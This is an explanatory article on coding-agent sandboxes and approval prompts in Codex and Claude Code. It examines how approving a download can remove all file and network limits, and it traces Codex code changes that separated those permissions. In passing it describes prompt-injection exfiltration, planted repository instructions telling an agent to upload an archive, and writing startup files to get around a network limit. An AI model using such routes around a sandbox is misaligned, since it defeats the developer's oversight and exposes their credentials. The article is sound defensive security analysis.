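# All-or-nothing permissions in coding-agent sandboxes, and why approving network access can lift other limits

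## How a coding agent's sandbox and approvals work

A coding agent is a language model connected to a program, usually called the harness, that lets the model read and edit a software project's files and run shell commands on the developer's own computer. The harness can run these commands inside a sandbox, which is a set of limits that the operating system enforces on the files and network hosts a command can use. When a command needs something the sandbox forbids, the harness can stop and ask the user or an automatic reviewer for approval.

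Suppose a developer asks an agent for a program that uses an external library. The agent runs the package manager, the tool that fetches libraries, but the download fails because the sandbox blocks network access. The developer sees a prompt to allow the download and approves it. In some cases, the harness then reruns the command without a sandbox. The developer meant only to let the command reach the package registry, but it can now also change any file that the developer's account can change.

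Approving the same download can give a coding agent very different access, depending on the kind of prompt. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can request an escalation, which runs a command with more access than the current sandbox gives. *Clarify escalation guidance for sandbox-related network failures* (daniel-oai, 2026) describes a new Rust program that needed an escalation because the download of its only dependency failed when the package manager looked up the registry's address. In the same month, OpenAI (2026) described another kind of Codex prompt, which covers a single host on a single port. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, also has both kinds. According to Anthropic's documentation as of October 2026, a command that contacts a new host stays in the sandbox while someone decides about that host, but a command that fails and gets an approved "unsandboxed" retry runs with no limits on files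 or network.

### Two separate controls

The sandbox limits what a command can do once it runs, and the approval policy determines when the harness must stop and ask for approval. *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of UT Austin course slides, summarizes the two as what the agent can touch and when it must ask. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as of June 2026, makes the same distinction for Codex.

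Sandboxing and approvals vary independently. A harness that never prompts for approval can run every command in a tight sandbox, where forbidden actions fail. Another may require approval for every command but have no sandbox, in which case each approved command runs with the developer's full access.

Asking for approval is a weak limit on its own, because whoever answers sees only the text of a command, which may reveal little about what the command will do. The UT Austin slides give two examples. A rule that forbids the agent's file-reading tool to open private keys doesn't stop a shell command from printing the same file. A rule that matches the opening words of a deletion command doesn't catch a script that deletes files. The operating system applies the sandbox to the running process, so the sandbox's limits apply however the command is worded.

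*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general reason for putting the limits there. It compares the model to an untrusted user of a computer and the harness to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls access to everything else. In all four agents the study tested, the check on file access ran at the same privilege level as the code that handles incoming text. All four were general-purpose assistants. The study excludes coding agents on the ground that their environments are more tightly controlled, so its results do not transfer directly to them, but the comparison with an operating system still applies.

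Sandboxes are also meant to reduce how often people are prompted for approval. Before Codex had a sandbox on Windows, users could either approve nearly every command, including reads, or let everything run without limits, according to Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing reduced prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. That is a vendor's figure about its own product, and it doesn't measure how many accidents were avoided.

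### The life of one command

A command begins as text. The model proposes it and the harness checks it against the approval policy, which may call for a prompt before anything runs. If no prompt is due, the harness has the operating system start the command with reduced permissions. Four mechanisms do most of this work on macOS and Linux:

- Seatbelt, a framework built into macOS, runs a process under a profile of the operations open to it.
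- bubblewrap, a Linux program, starts a command with a restricted view of the file system and, if the harness wants, with no network connection.
- Landlock, a feature of the Linux kernel, restricts which files a process can use.
- seccomp, also in the Linux kernel, filters system calls (the requests a program makes to the kernel) and can block those that open network connections.

Products can change which of these mechanisms they use. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) listed Landlock and seccomp for Codex on Linux in December 2025, but by June 2026 OpenAI's documentation listed bubblewrap and seccomp as the default. According to Wiesen, Windows has no ready equivalent, which is one reason narrow limits are harder to build there.

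The sandbox's limits apply to the program named in the command and to every process it starts. A package manager, for example, may start a compiler, a shell and the library's install scripts, all of which inherit the sandbox. OpenAI's *Sandbox* (June 2026) describes Git, package managers and test runners as running under the same boundary as the command that started them. Without inheritance, a sandbox would be nearly useless, because any command could start a second program to do what the first could not. *Permission Denied* (2026), which evaluates coding agents, therefore checks the limits before each agent starts. Some probes attempt forbidden actions directly, and others look for ways around the limits through nested shells and child processes.

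A command that starts without a sandbox also starts its child processes without one. So a developer who approves a package download outside the sandbox also lets the package's install scripts run there, whether or not the prompt lists them.

When a sandboxed command runs into a limit, it gets an error, usually an unhelpful one. In *Permission Denied*, the agents see ordinary system errors: a refused web request, a read-only file system, an operation not permitted. Network errors can be even vaguer. For programs that try to open their own connection from inside Claude Code's sandbox, Anthropic lists messages such as "Could not resolve host" and "Network is unreachable", which also appear when a computer is offline. The change by daniel-oai dealt with this confusion in Codex, which could mistake a blocked lookup for a temporary network fault and never ask for more access.

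The model thus often has to guess that the sandbox caused the failure, and the error may not identify the missing host or path. The model can ask to rerun the command with no limits without knowing what was blocked, which is probably part of why people who build harnesses like this option. Errors can be more specific, though. According to its October 2026 documentation, Claude Code adds the name of the denied host to the command's result.

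The model then asks for the escalation, and the harness passes the request to the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a setup in which a separate reviewing agent can answer in the user's place. If the policy doesn't allow asking, the error goes back to the model, and the agent must find another way or give up. In an early Codex change, *refactor handle_function_call() into smaller functions* (#965), the code returns the failure to the model if approvals are off, and otherwise asks the user whether to retry the command without the sandbox. This approval is all-or-nothing because it removes the whole sandbox from the command instead of adding only the access the command needs.

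After the user approves a command, the harness restarts it and chooses the limits for the new run. It doesn't have to remove them all. It could keep the old sandbox and allow one more host, if it can express that rule and the operating system can enforce it. Sometimes the command doesn't need to be rerun. Claude Code sends its sandboxed traffic through a filtering proxy, a local program that allows or blocks connections by host name. Because the proxy runs outside the sandbox, it can hold a connection open while the user decides, and adding a host to its list doesn't change the file limits.

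Either way, the new access lasts for the rest of the run. The package manager may need the network for only a few seconds, but an install script that starts after the download has the same access.

### Permissions as three sets

A small model makes the different kinds of approval easier to compare. Write a sandbox policy as three sets:

P = (R, W, H)

R contains the paths a command can read, W the paths it can write, and H the hosts it can reach. In a typical starting policy, R is most of the disk, W is the workspace (the project directories the user has given the agent) plus a place for temporary files, and H is empty. Wiesen describes Codex's default in roughly these terms.

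Suppose the download needs two hosts, one with the package index and one with the packages. The harness could add those two hosts to H, or it could replace all three sets with "everything".

| | Before the approval | Two hosts added | Sandbox removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable paths | most of the disk | most of the disk | everything |
| Writable paths | workspace, temporary files | workspace, temporary files | everything |
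| Reachable hosts | none | two | everything |

"Everything" means everything the developer's own account can access. The operating system's ordinary protections still apply, so the command does not gain administrator rights. Those protections offer limited help on a personal computer, because the files people care about most tend to belong to their own account.

Excess privilege is the access a command receives minus the access it needed. If the command receives (R₁, W₁, H₁) and needed (R₀, W₀, H₀), the excess is

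(R₁ − R₀, W₁ − W₀, H₁ − H₀)

where the minus sign means "the members of one set that are not in the other". With the two-host grant, the excess in hosts is empty. Some excess in files remains, because installing a library does not require reading most of the disk, but that excess was there before the approval and the yes did not add to it. With the sandbox removed, the excess takes in every other host on the internet and every writable path outside the workspace that the installation had no use for.

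Many package managers keep a cache in the user's home directory, outside the workspace, so a real task may need access to two hosts and one directory. The model can express that by adding one path to W. It is less suited to Unix sockets, which are file-like endpoints through which programs talk to local services such as Docker. A socket has a path like a file, but access to it can amount to control of whatever the service controls. The model also measures access, which is a poor proxy for harm because one file of passwords matters more than ten thousand temporary files.

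Coarse permission groupings are easy to find. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes a read-only tier, a tier for editing and testing inside an isolated workspace, and a full-access tier. The full-access tier covers network access, credentials, package publishing and destructive file operations. This is a reasonable way to rank risk. But if users grant permissions by tier, it has the same problem as the opening example, because a command that needs to reach one host requires the same tier as a command that wipes a directory.

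### Least privilege, and the trouble with knowing the need

Least privilege is an old rule in computer security that a program should have only the access its job requires. For instance, an account used only for backups should have no right to install software. In the notation above, a grant's excess should be empty, or as close to empty as the system allows.

Limiting an agent to the permissions a job needs requires knowing what those permissions are. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find out by experiment. It examines the instruction files that agents read in a code repository, where an attacker can plant demands for access that the job does not need. In the paper's running example, a developer wants to rename a function, but the repository's instructions tell the agent to upload an archive to an outside host first. A language model translates that demand into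 separate permissions to read the archive, run the transfer program and connect to the host. The system then runs the task with all the permissions and again with one missing, from the same starting state each time. If the code passes its tests in both runs, the missing permission was unnecessary. The method flagged all 314 malicious instruction files and wrongly flagged 3 of 85 harmless ones. On average, each file took 44 seconds and cost 22 US cents to check.

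The experiment shows that a sandbox can withhold one of the read, write and connect permissions while leaving the others in place. It also shows that whether a permission is "needed" depends on the task and the test of success. Even with both specified, there may be more than one minimal set of permissions. If a package manager can fetch from either of two mirrors, the download still works when the sandbox blocks one mirror but fails when it blocks both.

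A harness cannot stop to run trials like these during a session. Its needs become clear one failure at a time. A command fails on one host, the user approves that host, and the next attempt fails on another. Each narrow grant may require a prompt, and people who see many prompts stop reading them, a problem that Anthropic calls approval fatigue. An all-or-nothing approval requires only one prompt, and this advantage explains the design better than carelessness does.

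### Why file limits and network limits depend on each other

When a single approval grants both file and network access, the combined risk is greater than the sum of the two. Anthropic argued in *Beyond permission prompts* that a sandbox needs both file and network limits, because each fails without the other.

By default, as of October 2026, sandboxed commands in Claude Code could read nearly the whole computer, including files with credentials. A program that can read a private key can't send it anywhere without a network connection, but it may be able to once network access is allowed. In terms of the three sets, a leak requires a secret in R and a suitable destination in H, and the usual starting policy blocks only the destination. Wiesen gives the same reason for wanting a strong network limit on Windows. The danger exists even with a well-behaved agent, because a prompt injection, which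 is text in a file, web page or tool output that an agent follows as if it were the user's instruction, can make the agent serve someone else's purpose.

The network limit also depends on the file limit. If H is empty but the command can write anywhere, it can alter a file that a program outside the sandbox will later run or read as configuration, such as a shell's startup file or the harness's own settings. When that program next runs, it has network access and acts on whatever the command wrote. The network limit therefore holds only while W excludes such files. This matters for approvals because changes made by a command that ran once without a sandbox remain in place, and can take effect later, even if the next command is back inside the limits.

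Anthropic argues this point but gives no measurements. Its 2025 claim that an agent without file limits could "easily escape the sandbox" is a little strong, because how easy it is to escape depends on which files are writable and what runs afterwards. But the steps are simple, and none is specific to Claude Code.

The same post claims, less convincingly, that sandboxing leaves even a successful prompt injection "fully isolated". The company's October 2026 documentation says that sandboxing reduces risk but is not a complete boundary, and that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let data leave. Narrow grants can also carry this risk, because a host that serves packages may also accept uploads, and limiting which hosts the agent can reach does not control whether it fetches a library or sends a file.

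## Codex: a request for the network that takes a command out of the sandbox

Codex runs on a developer's own computer from a terminal, a desktop app or a code editor. In each of them the user chooses one of three sandbox modes, which OpenAI described in June 2026 roughly as follows:

- `read-only` lets Codex inspect files. Editing a file or running a command needs approval.
- `workspace-write` also lets Codex edit files in the workspace and run routine commands there. This is the default for local work.
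- `danger-full-access` removes the sandbox, so commands have no file limits and no network limits.

The approval policy is a separate setting. The usual policy, `on-request`, starts commands in the sandbox and relies on the model to request more access, while `never` turns off the approval prompts. According to OpenAI's security documentation, Codex recommends `workspace-write` with `on-request` when it starts in a version-controlled folder and `read-only` otherwise, presumably because version control makes a bad edit easier to undo.

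In `workspace-write` mode, commands have no network access unless the user turns it on. They can write to temporary directories such as `/tmp` and to most of the project directory. Codex keeps three directories in the project read-only: `.git`, which holds the project's history and Git settings, and `.codex` and `.agents`, which hold agent configuration. If `.git` is a file pointing to a directory elsewhere, Codex protects that directory too. Programs outside the sandbox read these directories, so protecting them helps enforce the network limit.

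The exceptions make even a routine commit fail in the default sandbox, because Git records changes by writing to `.git`. An agent has to ask for more access before it can commit its work.

Reading is much less restricted. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model*, part of a guide to Codex, warns that as of April 2026 Codex could read most files on a computer regardless of the user's configuration, even though OpenAI's documentation described such reads as configurable.

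### A Rust program with one dependency

OpenAI's change #13051, which daniel-oai made on 27 February 2026, came with steps to reproduce the problem. In an empty temporary directory, a user starts Codex with `workspace-write` and `on-request`, then asks for a new Rust app with one dependency, the error-handling library `anyhow`. Cargo, Rust's package manager, has to contact a public registry to fetch the library. The sandbox blocks the connection, and the command fails with an error such as "Could not resolve host: index.crates.io".

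Before the change, Codex instructed the model to rerun a command that "fails because of sandboxing", using a setting called `require_escalated`. Cargo's error doesn't mention a sandbox, so the revised instructions add "a likely sandbox-related network error" to the reasons for escalating, such as failed host lookups, failed registry access and failed dependency downloads.

The change only rewords text for the model. It adds no way for the harness to tell a blocked connection from a broken one, so the model still has to guess. daniel-oai tested the fix by rebuilding Codex and repeating the same request, and claimed only that escalation should now be "more likely". If the developer's internet connection is down, the new wording may also lead the model to ask to run a command outside the sandbox, which wouldn't help.

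An escalation request includes a field called `justification`, where the model writes a short question for the user. The example in OpenAI's instructions is "Do you want to download and install dependencies for this project?" A developer who has just asked for a program with a dependency has good reason to say yes. The question explains what the command is for but doesn't mention files or that the command would run outside the sandbox. The instructions also tell the model to make the request without messaging the user first, so this question may be the agent's only explanation.

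The table compares the access the command has in the sandbox, the access it needs and the access it gets after a yes.

| | Before the request | Needed for the download | After approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable paths | almost the whole disk | the project, the Rust tools, Cargo's cache | everything the developer's account can read |
| Writable paths | the project, except `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents`; temporary directories | the project, Cargo's cache | everything the developer's account can write |
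| Reachable hosts | none | the registry's index and the host that serves its packages | any host |

The middle column is an estimate because the description of the change names only the index host. The estimate also assumes that Cargo, like many package managers, needs to write to a cache outside the workspace.

The command needed to write to one more directory, but it can now write anywhere the developer can. That includes the three directories Codex had protected inside the project, which have nothing to do with fetching a library.

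The command the model reruns determines how much code gets this access. `cargo fetch` only downloads packages, while `cargo build` downloads any that are missing, compiles them and runs any build scripts they contain. The instructions tell the model to rerun the command that failed, which in a new project could easily be the build. A model could instead ask to run only the fetch outside the sandbox and then build inside it, which would keep the packages' own code under the usual limits.

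### The same request for other purposes

In February 2026, Codex's instructions used the same request for several unrelated needs, including writing to a directory outside the workspace, as tests that write to `/var` do, and opening a browser or another graphical program. A commit falls under the general rule about commands that fail because of the sandbox. It needs to write to one directory and doesn't need the network, but if the user approves an escalation for it, it gets network access too. This is the reverse of the problem in the Rust example, because a request about files also lifts the limit on which hosts the command can reach.

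The instructions also have the model request an escalation before running a destructive command, such as `rm`, that the user didn't explicitly ask for. This sensibly gives the user a chance to object, but escalation is an odd way to do it, because deleting a file in the workspace requires no more access than the sandbox already gives. The model needs only the user's consent, but it has to ask by requesting to run the command without the sandbox. If the user agrees and the command contains a mistake, such as a wrong path, the command can affect files that the sandbox would have protected.

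### Which requests still remove the whole sandbox

OpenAI's *chore* (#3822), an earlier edit to the instructions, made explicit what an approval meant. It changed the description from the user's consent for "more privileged actions" to consent "to run shell commands without the sandbox", and listed installing packages among the cases that called for approval. The model then made the request with a true-or-false flag, so it couldn't ask for a particular host or folder, but it had to explain in one sentence why it needed the escalated permissions. By the time of the Rust example, the model had to write a question about the action instead, which is friendlier to read but draws less attention to the access.

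OpenAI's change #7750, *refactoring with_escalated_permissions to use SandboxPermissions instead*, replaced the flag with a field that had a named value, `require_escalated`. Such a field can take other values, and it had gained another by early 2026. On 24 February, three days before the Rust change, *feat(core) Introduce Feature::RequestPermissions* (Hurd, 2026) introduced a first version of a request that keeps a command in the sandbox and adds a permission, such as writing to a specific folder.

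The clearest statement of the difference comes from Cunningham (2026), in *Clarify sandbox permission override helper semantics*, a change of 6 March that documented the three options for a single command:

- `UseDefault` runs the command in the current sandbox, unchanged.
- `RequireEscalated` asks to run it outside the sandbox.
- `WithAdditionalPermissions` asks to keep it in the sandbox, with wider access for that command only.

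Cunningham's change dealt with a confusing function name and didn't alter what Codex did. The function, `requires_additional_permissions`, seemed from its name to detect only the last of these options, but it also returned true for a request to leave the sandbox. Cunningham described the naming as security-sensitive and said it made checks in the code easy to misread. The function covered both kinds of request because Codex treated them alike up to a point. In a restricted sandbox, both called for a prompt, and Codex rejected both unless the approval policy was `on-request`. So the user couldn't tell just from being prompted whether the command would stay in the sandbox once approved.

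Later documents describe escalation the same way. In April, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) described it as a request to execute an action outside the sandbox. In July, OpenAI's *Permissions* introduced a beta feature called permission profiles, which set file and network rules separately. Those profiles govern sandboxed commands, while approved escalations "use their own controls". Suppose a profile blocks reads of a password file and allows network access to only one host. If the user approves a `require_escalated` request, the command runs outside the sandbox that would have enforced both rules.

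The default was still the same in September 2026. OpenAI's *权限* (Chinese for "Permissions") lists `workspace-write` and `on-request` for the standard mode, in which Codex asks before using the internet or going beyond the workspace. It describes these prompts only as requests for additional access, which could mean either kind of request. `require_escalated` most likely still removed the whole sandbox then, although the code that shows this most directly is six months older.

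A command can also run outside the sandbox without a new prompt if it matches a saved rule, and in `danger-full-access` mode every command does. Some approvals leave the sandbox in place. OpenAI's documentation on automatic review lists network requests that the sandbox or policy has blocked separately from shell commands that request an escalation. The prompts for a single host and port that OpenAI added in February 2026 cover these blocked network requests, and an approval can apply once or for the rest of the session.

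### Opening the network for every command

A user who doesn't want to approve downloads one at a time can set `network_access = true` for `workspace-write` mode. Commands can then use the network from inside the sandbox under the same file limits, so H grows while R and W stay the same. Cargo might still fail because it can't write to its cache, but the user can make that directory writable without removing the sandbox.

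This is much closer to what the developer in the Rust example wanted to allow. The drawback is that the setting applies to every command and, unless the user also turns on the filtering proxy, to every host. OpenAI described how the two settings combine as of June 2026:

| Network access | Filtering proxy | What commands can reach |
|---|---|---|
| off | on | nothing; the proxy has no effect |
| on | off | any host |
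| on | on | only hosts that the user's rules allow |

The proxy is off by default, and when it is on with no rules, it allows no outside hosts. Downloads can therefore still fail after a user turns on the proxy, either because network access itself is off or because the list of allowed hosts is empty.

Without the proxy, the developer has two broad options, and neither is safer in every respect. An escalation gives one command access to every file and host that the developer's account can reach. The network setting gives every command access to every host but keeps the limits on writing files.

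Escalation clearly puts files at greater risk, since a command under `network_access = true` still can't write outside the workspace and temporary directories. But the setting may create a greater risk of leaks, because it lets any command in the session both read a credential and send it somewhere. If an agent runs 200 commands and only one is a download, the other 199 have network access they didn't need, and the user isn't prompted about any of them. An escalated command could leak the same credential, but only during one run that the user had a chance to refuse. A user can reduce the risk from the setting by turning it on for a single terminal session instead of saving it in the configuration file.

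With the proxy on and a short list of hosts, the setting comes close to the middle column of the earlier table. It still applies to every command, and the user has to know the hosts in advance and write them into a configuration file. That is reasonable for a team that always uses the same registries, but answering a prompt is much less work for someone trying out a new tool.

OpenAI's advice makes full access more tempting than it should be. For users who want Codex to edit files and run commands with network access and no prompts, the June documentation recommends `danger-full-access` and advises caution. The same documentation explains `network_access = true` and notes that users can turn off prompts in any sandbox mode, so a user could instead combine `workspace-write`, an open network and the `never` policy. That would give unattended commands the same network access and keep the limits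 on where they can write.

### When the network stays closed after a yes

Codex can also give a command too little access. The title of issue #15309 in the Codex repository reports approved commands that still lacked network access, the opposite of the failure in the Rust example. The title alone doesn't establish the cause or how many users had the problem.

Another report concerns settings rather than approvals. In *Codex Desktop Full access enabled* (2026), a May thread on the OpenAI Developer Community forum, a participant discusses a case where new chats started with the network off even though the global configuration had `network_access = true`. The participant guessed from the symptoms that the desktop app was reusing old permission data. The thread is weak evidence about Codex in general.

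These reports are about whether the harness applies a user's choice to the process it starts, so they don't conflict with the code's definition of an escalation. But if a download keeps failing after the user has allowed it, the obvious next step is to try a wider permission, and the user may never learn that the narrower one would have worked without the bug.

### OpenAI's reason for allowing escalation

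OpenAI argues that ordinary work stops without escalation. Trębacz and colleagues write that the actions outside the default limits are often "mundane network calls or simple python scripts", and that waiting for a person to approve them can make long background sessions impossible. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720, about 7%, went beyond it. In manual approval mode, each of the 720 would have interrupted someone. Trębacz and colleagues call the snapshot illustrative and note that the ratio depends on the work and the sandbox's settings.

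They also argue that a looser limit can leave users safer than one that is too inconvenient, because people who get tired of the prompts may switch to full access, where the sandbox no longer blocks anything.

The instructions to the model reflect the same priorities. In change #3822, OpenAI acknowledged that approvals interrupt the user, but told the model to request them when important work required it and not to let the sandbox deter it from the task. By that standard, it is a bug when an agent quietly gives up after a blocked download, and the February 2026 change fixes it.

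This is a good argument for giving the agent some way past the network limit, but a much weaker one for lifting the file limits at the same time. The Rust program would have built just as well if the approval had added only the registry's hosts and Cargo's cache directory. The best counterargument is that narrow grants can take several prompts, which could push more people to full access. Whether that risk outweighs the extra access given by a broad approval depends on how many of those 720 actions needed only a host or two and how many needed several things at once, which the snapshot doesn't show.

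OpenAI uses narrower network limits internally. OpenAI (2026) says in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* that it does not run Codex with open-ended outbound access. Its network policy allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. Its published configuration also restricts Codex to the `read-only` and `workspace-write` modes, which rules out `danger-full-access`. The company still lets some common commands run outside the sandbox without approval, so it still makes some broad exceptions. But it evidently finds host-by-host limits workable for everyday development, at least with a security team to maintain the list.

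The hosted version of Codex avoids the problem differently. According to OpenAI, Codex cloud runs in containers that the company manages and works in two phases. The setup phase has network access and installs the dependencies that the user has specified. Codex then removes any secrets configured for the environment and starts the agent, which is offline by default. The download needs no approval because it finishes before the agent runs its first command. A developer can do much the same on a personal computer by installing dependencies before starting Codex, but only for libraries they know they will need. If the agent discovers halfway through a task that it needs another library, local Codex has to ask for approval.

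## Codex: how separate file and network permissions were added

Codex can grant only the permissions its code can represent. If the code can represent "no sandbox" but not "the same sandbox plus one host", an agent running locally that needs another library from one host has to ask to run without a sandbox. Between February and April 2026, OpenAI's engineers added many of the missing permissions.

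### Six policies, four of them with names

A command may be able to write nowhere, only in the workspace, or everywhere. If we treat the network as either on or off and leave read access aside for now, these three write levels give six possible policies. Codex's older modes covered four of them.

| Where commands can write | Network off | Network on |
|---|---|---|
| nowhere | `read-only` | no mode until 4 March 2026 |
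| the workspace | `workspace-write` | `workspace-write` with `network_access = true` |
| everywhere | no mode | `danger-full-access` |

The count is a simplification, since users could also add writable directories to `workspace-write`, but both gaps matter in practice. An agent that answers questions about a project may need to read documentation on the web without changing any files, but under the old modes it also got write access to the workspace. An agent that sorts files across a home directory may need to write almost anywhere without using the network, but under the old modes it got network access too.

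Turning off the network without limiting writes gives only partial protection, but it does stop the agent's own commands from sending anything out.

Codex's old modes were variants of one data type, `SandboxPolicy`. The `WorkspaceWrite` variant had a field for network access, but the `ReadOnly` variant did not. Chen (2026) explains in *Feat: Preserve network access on read-only sandbox policies* that Codex could combine several permissions into a read-only policy with the network on, but then had nowhere to store the network permission. On 4 March 2026, change #13409 added a true-or-false `network_access` field to `ReadOnly`. The field is false by default, so older saved policies kept their meaning. The change also made the approval prompt list network access when a request includes it.

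The policy with unlimited writing and no network took longer. In change #19231, of 23 April, OpenAI lists it among the policies that the old type could not faithfully express. The danger was that Codex would convert it to `ExternalSandbox`, a value for cases where an outside program isolates the files. That is a different situation from a user choosing to have no file limits. The new version of the code therefore records who enforces the limits as well as what they are:

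- `Managed` means that Codex enforces a file policy and a network policy, either of which can be unrestricted.
- `Disabled` means that Codex applies no sandbox. The old `danger-full-access` mode becomes this.
- `External` means that another program isolates the files, while Codex still keeps a network policy.

With `Managed`, all six combinations in the table have a representation.

### An approval with no place for a sandbox

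Approvals for escalation requests had a similar problem. Before change #12839, of 26 February, an approval could record that Codex should rerun a command, but it had no field for the sandbox to use (Bolin, 2026, *feat: include sandbox config with escalation request*).

Part of the trouble was an empty value. In Rust, Codex's programming language, `None` marks an optional field with nothing in it. An empty sandbox field might mean "run this without a sandbox" or "nothing special here, so use the current sandbox". Those meanings are about as far apart as two permissions can be, and any code that reads the field has to know which one applies. Bolin replaced the empty value with three named ones:

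- `Unsandboxed` runs the command with no sandbox.
- `TurnDefault` runs it in the sandbox for the current turn, which is the agent's work on one user message. Codex looks up that sandbox at the moment it runs the command.
- `Permissions(...)` runs it in a sandbox with the permissions listed in the parentheses.

These match the three options for a single command that Cunningham documented a week later, and Bolin added tests that check the match.

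The gap Bolin documented affected skill scripts. A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent can load for a particular kind of task. It can declare the permissions its scripts need. Under `zsh-fork`, one of Codex's methods for running shell commands, a script that declared no permissions could run without a sandbox after an escalation. A script that did declare permissions could lose its limits when Codex ran it again or reused an approval from earlier in the session. Reusing an approval is more troubling because the user sees no new prompt. Bolin calls the gap unsafe but reports no incident, and doesn't say it affects ordinary commands such as the Cargo download.

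After the change, a script ran in the turn's sandbox unless it had declared permissions, in which case it ran with exactly those, even if they were narrower than the turn's. Bolin already expected to add declared permissions to the turn's permissions instead of replacing them, and Chen's *merge skill permission profiles into the turn sandbox for zsh-fork execs* (#13496) soon followed.

Exact permissions can limit a script to less access than the rest of the session, which suits a script that only formats text. But the script's author must list everything the script touches, and the script fails if they forget a directory. Merging the script's permissions with those of the turn's sandbox is more convenient, but it also gives the script any unneeded access the sandbox already had.

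Bolin's fix was also partial because Codex had two descriptions of permissions at the time, and an approval had to be able to hold either. One was `PermissionProfile`, a short list of file and network permissions. The other was `Permissions`, a fuller structure from *feat: introduce Permissions* (Bolin, 2026) that also covers environment variables and Windows settings. Bolin called the arrangement temporary and expected Codex to use a single type eventually.

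### Splitting files from the network

Adding a field to `ReadOnly` fixed one missing combination, but the old type would have needed another fix for the next one. *config* (#13434), a change from about the same time, attributes the underlying problem to `SandboxPolicy` mixing three jobs: reading settings from several layers of configuration files, representing the file limits, and carrying a basic network setting.

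The change added separate policy types for files and the network, `FileSystemSandboxPolicy` and `NetworkSandboxPolicy`. It also added named permission profiles to Codex's configuration file, `config.toml`. A user could now set file rules and host rules independently within the same profile.

The macOS and Linux sandboxes still took the old `SandboxPolicy` type, so Codex had to convert each profile back to it before running a command. This limited which paths a profile could make writable. In one of the change's tests, Codex refuses to load a profile that grants write access to `/tmp` because the path is outside the workspace. Under that version, a profile for the Rust program could not have included Cargo's cache directory.

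In another test, a profile makes the project writable but its `docs` directory read-only. The new file policy records both rules. The converted policy lists `docs` among the readable directories, but no field marks it as closed to writing. A sandbox that received only the old type therefore could not have enforced the rule about `docs`.

By late April the conversion ran mainly in the other direction. OpenAI describes the old type as a compatibility layer that maps into profiles. A related change, #19449, narrowed the old `ReadOnly` and `WorkspaceWrite` variants so that both always allow reading the whole disk, and OpenAI moved partial read access to the new types. On 27 April, OpenAI made Codex derive its default configuration as profiles too. A user who chose `workspace-write` would notice no difference, but the harness could now represent much narrower policies than that user could request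 by choosing a mode.

### A profile for the Rust program

The July 2026 documentation has three built-in profiles, `:read-only`, `:workspace` and `:danger-full-access`, and lets users define their own. In the syntax that OpenAI gives there, a profile for the Rust program with one dependency might look like this:

```toml
default_permissions = "rust-app"

[permissions.rust-app]
extends = ":workspace"

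[permissions.rust-app.filesystem]
"~/.cargo/registry" = "write"
"~/.ssh" = "deny"

[permissions.rust-app.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
".env" = "deny"

[permissions.rust-app.network]
enabled = true

[permissions.rust-app.network.domains]
"index.crates.io" = "allow"
"static.crates.io" = "allow"
```

The opening line selects the profile. Defining a profile without selecting it has no effect on ordinary sessions, which keep the older sandbox settings.

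The `extends` line bases the profile on the built-in `:workspace` profile, so commands can write in the project and in temporary directories, but `.git` and `.codex` stay read-only. OpenAI recommends extending a built-in profile because one written from scratch might leave those two directories writable by accident. Codex does not allow a profile to extend `:danger-full-access`, presumably because it has no sandbox to enforce added rules.

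In the file rules, `write` lets a command read, create, change, rename and delete files under a path, `read` allows only reading, and `deny` blocks both. The rule for `~/.cargo/registry` adds the directory where Cargo keeps downloaded packages. Cargo may also need access to other files under `~/.cargo`, which would require another line in the profile. Allowing all of `~/.cargo` would be simpler, but that directory also holds programs that the developer runs outside the sandbox.

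The rule for `~/.ssh` is needed to protect the developer's private keys because `:workspace` leaves most of the disk readable. A stricter profile could deny the root of the file system and then allow `:minimal`, a set of system paths that common tools need. This would take more work for Rust, because the compiler is usually in the developer's home directory and would also become unreadable.

Rules under `:workspace_roots` apply inside every project directory of the session, so the last file rule hides any `.env` file at the top level of each one. Developers often keep passwords in these files. A pattern such as `**/*.env` would cover subdirectories too.

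When file rules conflict, the rule with the more specific path applies. The project therefore stays writable while `.env` inside it stays hidden, and a user could also deny access to `~/Documents` but reopen one folder within it. If two rules name the same path, `deny` overrides `write`, and `write` overrides `read`.

Unlike in the file rules, a denied host stays blocked even if a more specific rule allows it. For example, if a user denies `*.example.com` and allows `docs.example.com`, Codex still blocks the documentation site. This is cautious, since a careless `allow` can't undo a broad `deny`, but it may surprise users who learn the file rules first.

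The `enabled` line turns on the network for sandboxed commands, and the two domain lines limit it to the registry's index and the host that serves the packages. The domain lines are easy to forget, but they provide most of the protection. OpenAI's guide says that a profile with the network on gets full network access by default, while its reference table says that Codex blocks domain requests if no entry allows them. The guide may be describing the network without the filtering proxy, and the table the network with it. Listing the hosts is safer in either case.

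This profile removes nearly all of the unneeded hosts and most of the unneeded writable paths that an approved escalation would allow. But every command in the session can still use the two hosts, even if it downloads nothing. Commands can also write to the package cache, so a build script could alter a cached package that another project later compiles outside the session. OpenAI gives the same warning about build steps, package manager hooks and files in shared directories, which other tools may run after the sandbox is gone.

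Codex also merges entries with the same profile name from different configuration files, so a company can define a base profile and a developer can add a directory to it. This saves repetition, but someone who wants to know what `rust-app` allows has to check every file that contributes to it.

### Requests for more access during a task

The user has to write a profile before it's clear what permissions the agent will need. Codex has three ways to add a narrower permission later without removing the sandbox.

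| Request | What starts it | What a yes adds | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional permissions | the model, when it proposes a command | the permissions listed with the command | that command |
| `request_permissions` | the model, through a separate tool | some or all of the permissions it asked for | the turn or the session |
| Host prompt | a blocked connection | one host on one port | once or the session |

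Hurd's first version of additional permissions, dated 24 February, described the extra access with two fields, `fs_read` and `fs_write`, whose names refer only to files. A day later, in change #12731, OpenAI replaced them with the shared `PermissionProfile` form, which came from the format that skills used to declare their permissions. By 5 March, a command could ask for `network`, `file_system` and `macos` permissions (Chen, 2026, *core/protocol*, #13499), and Codex merged these into the sandbox for the run.

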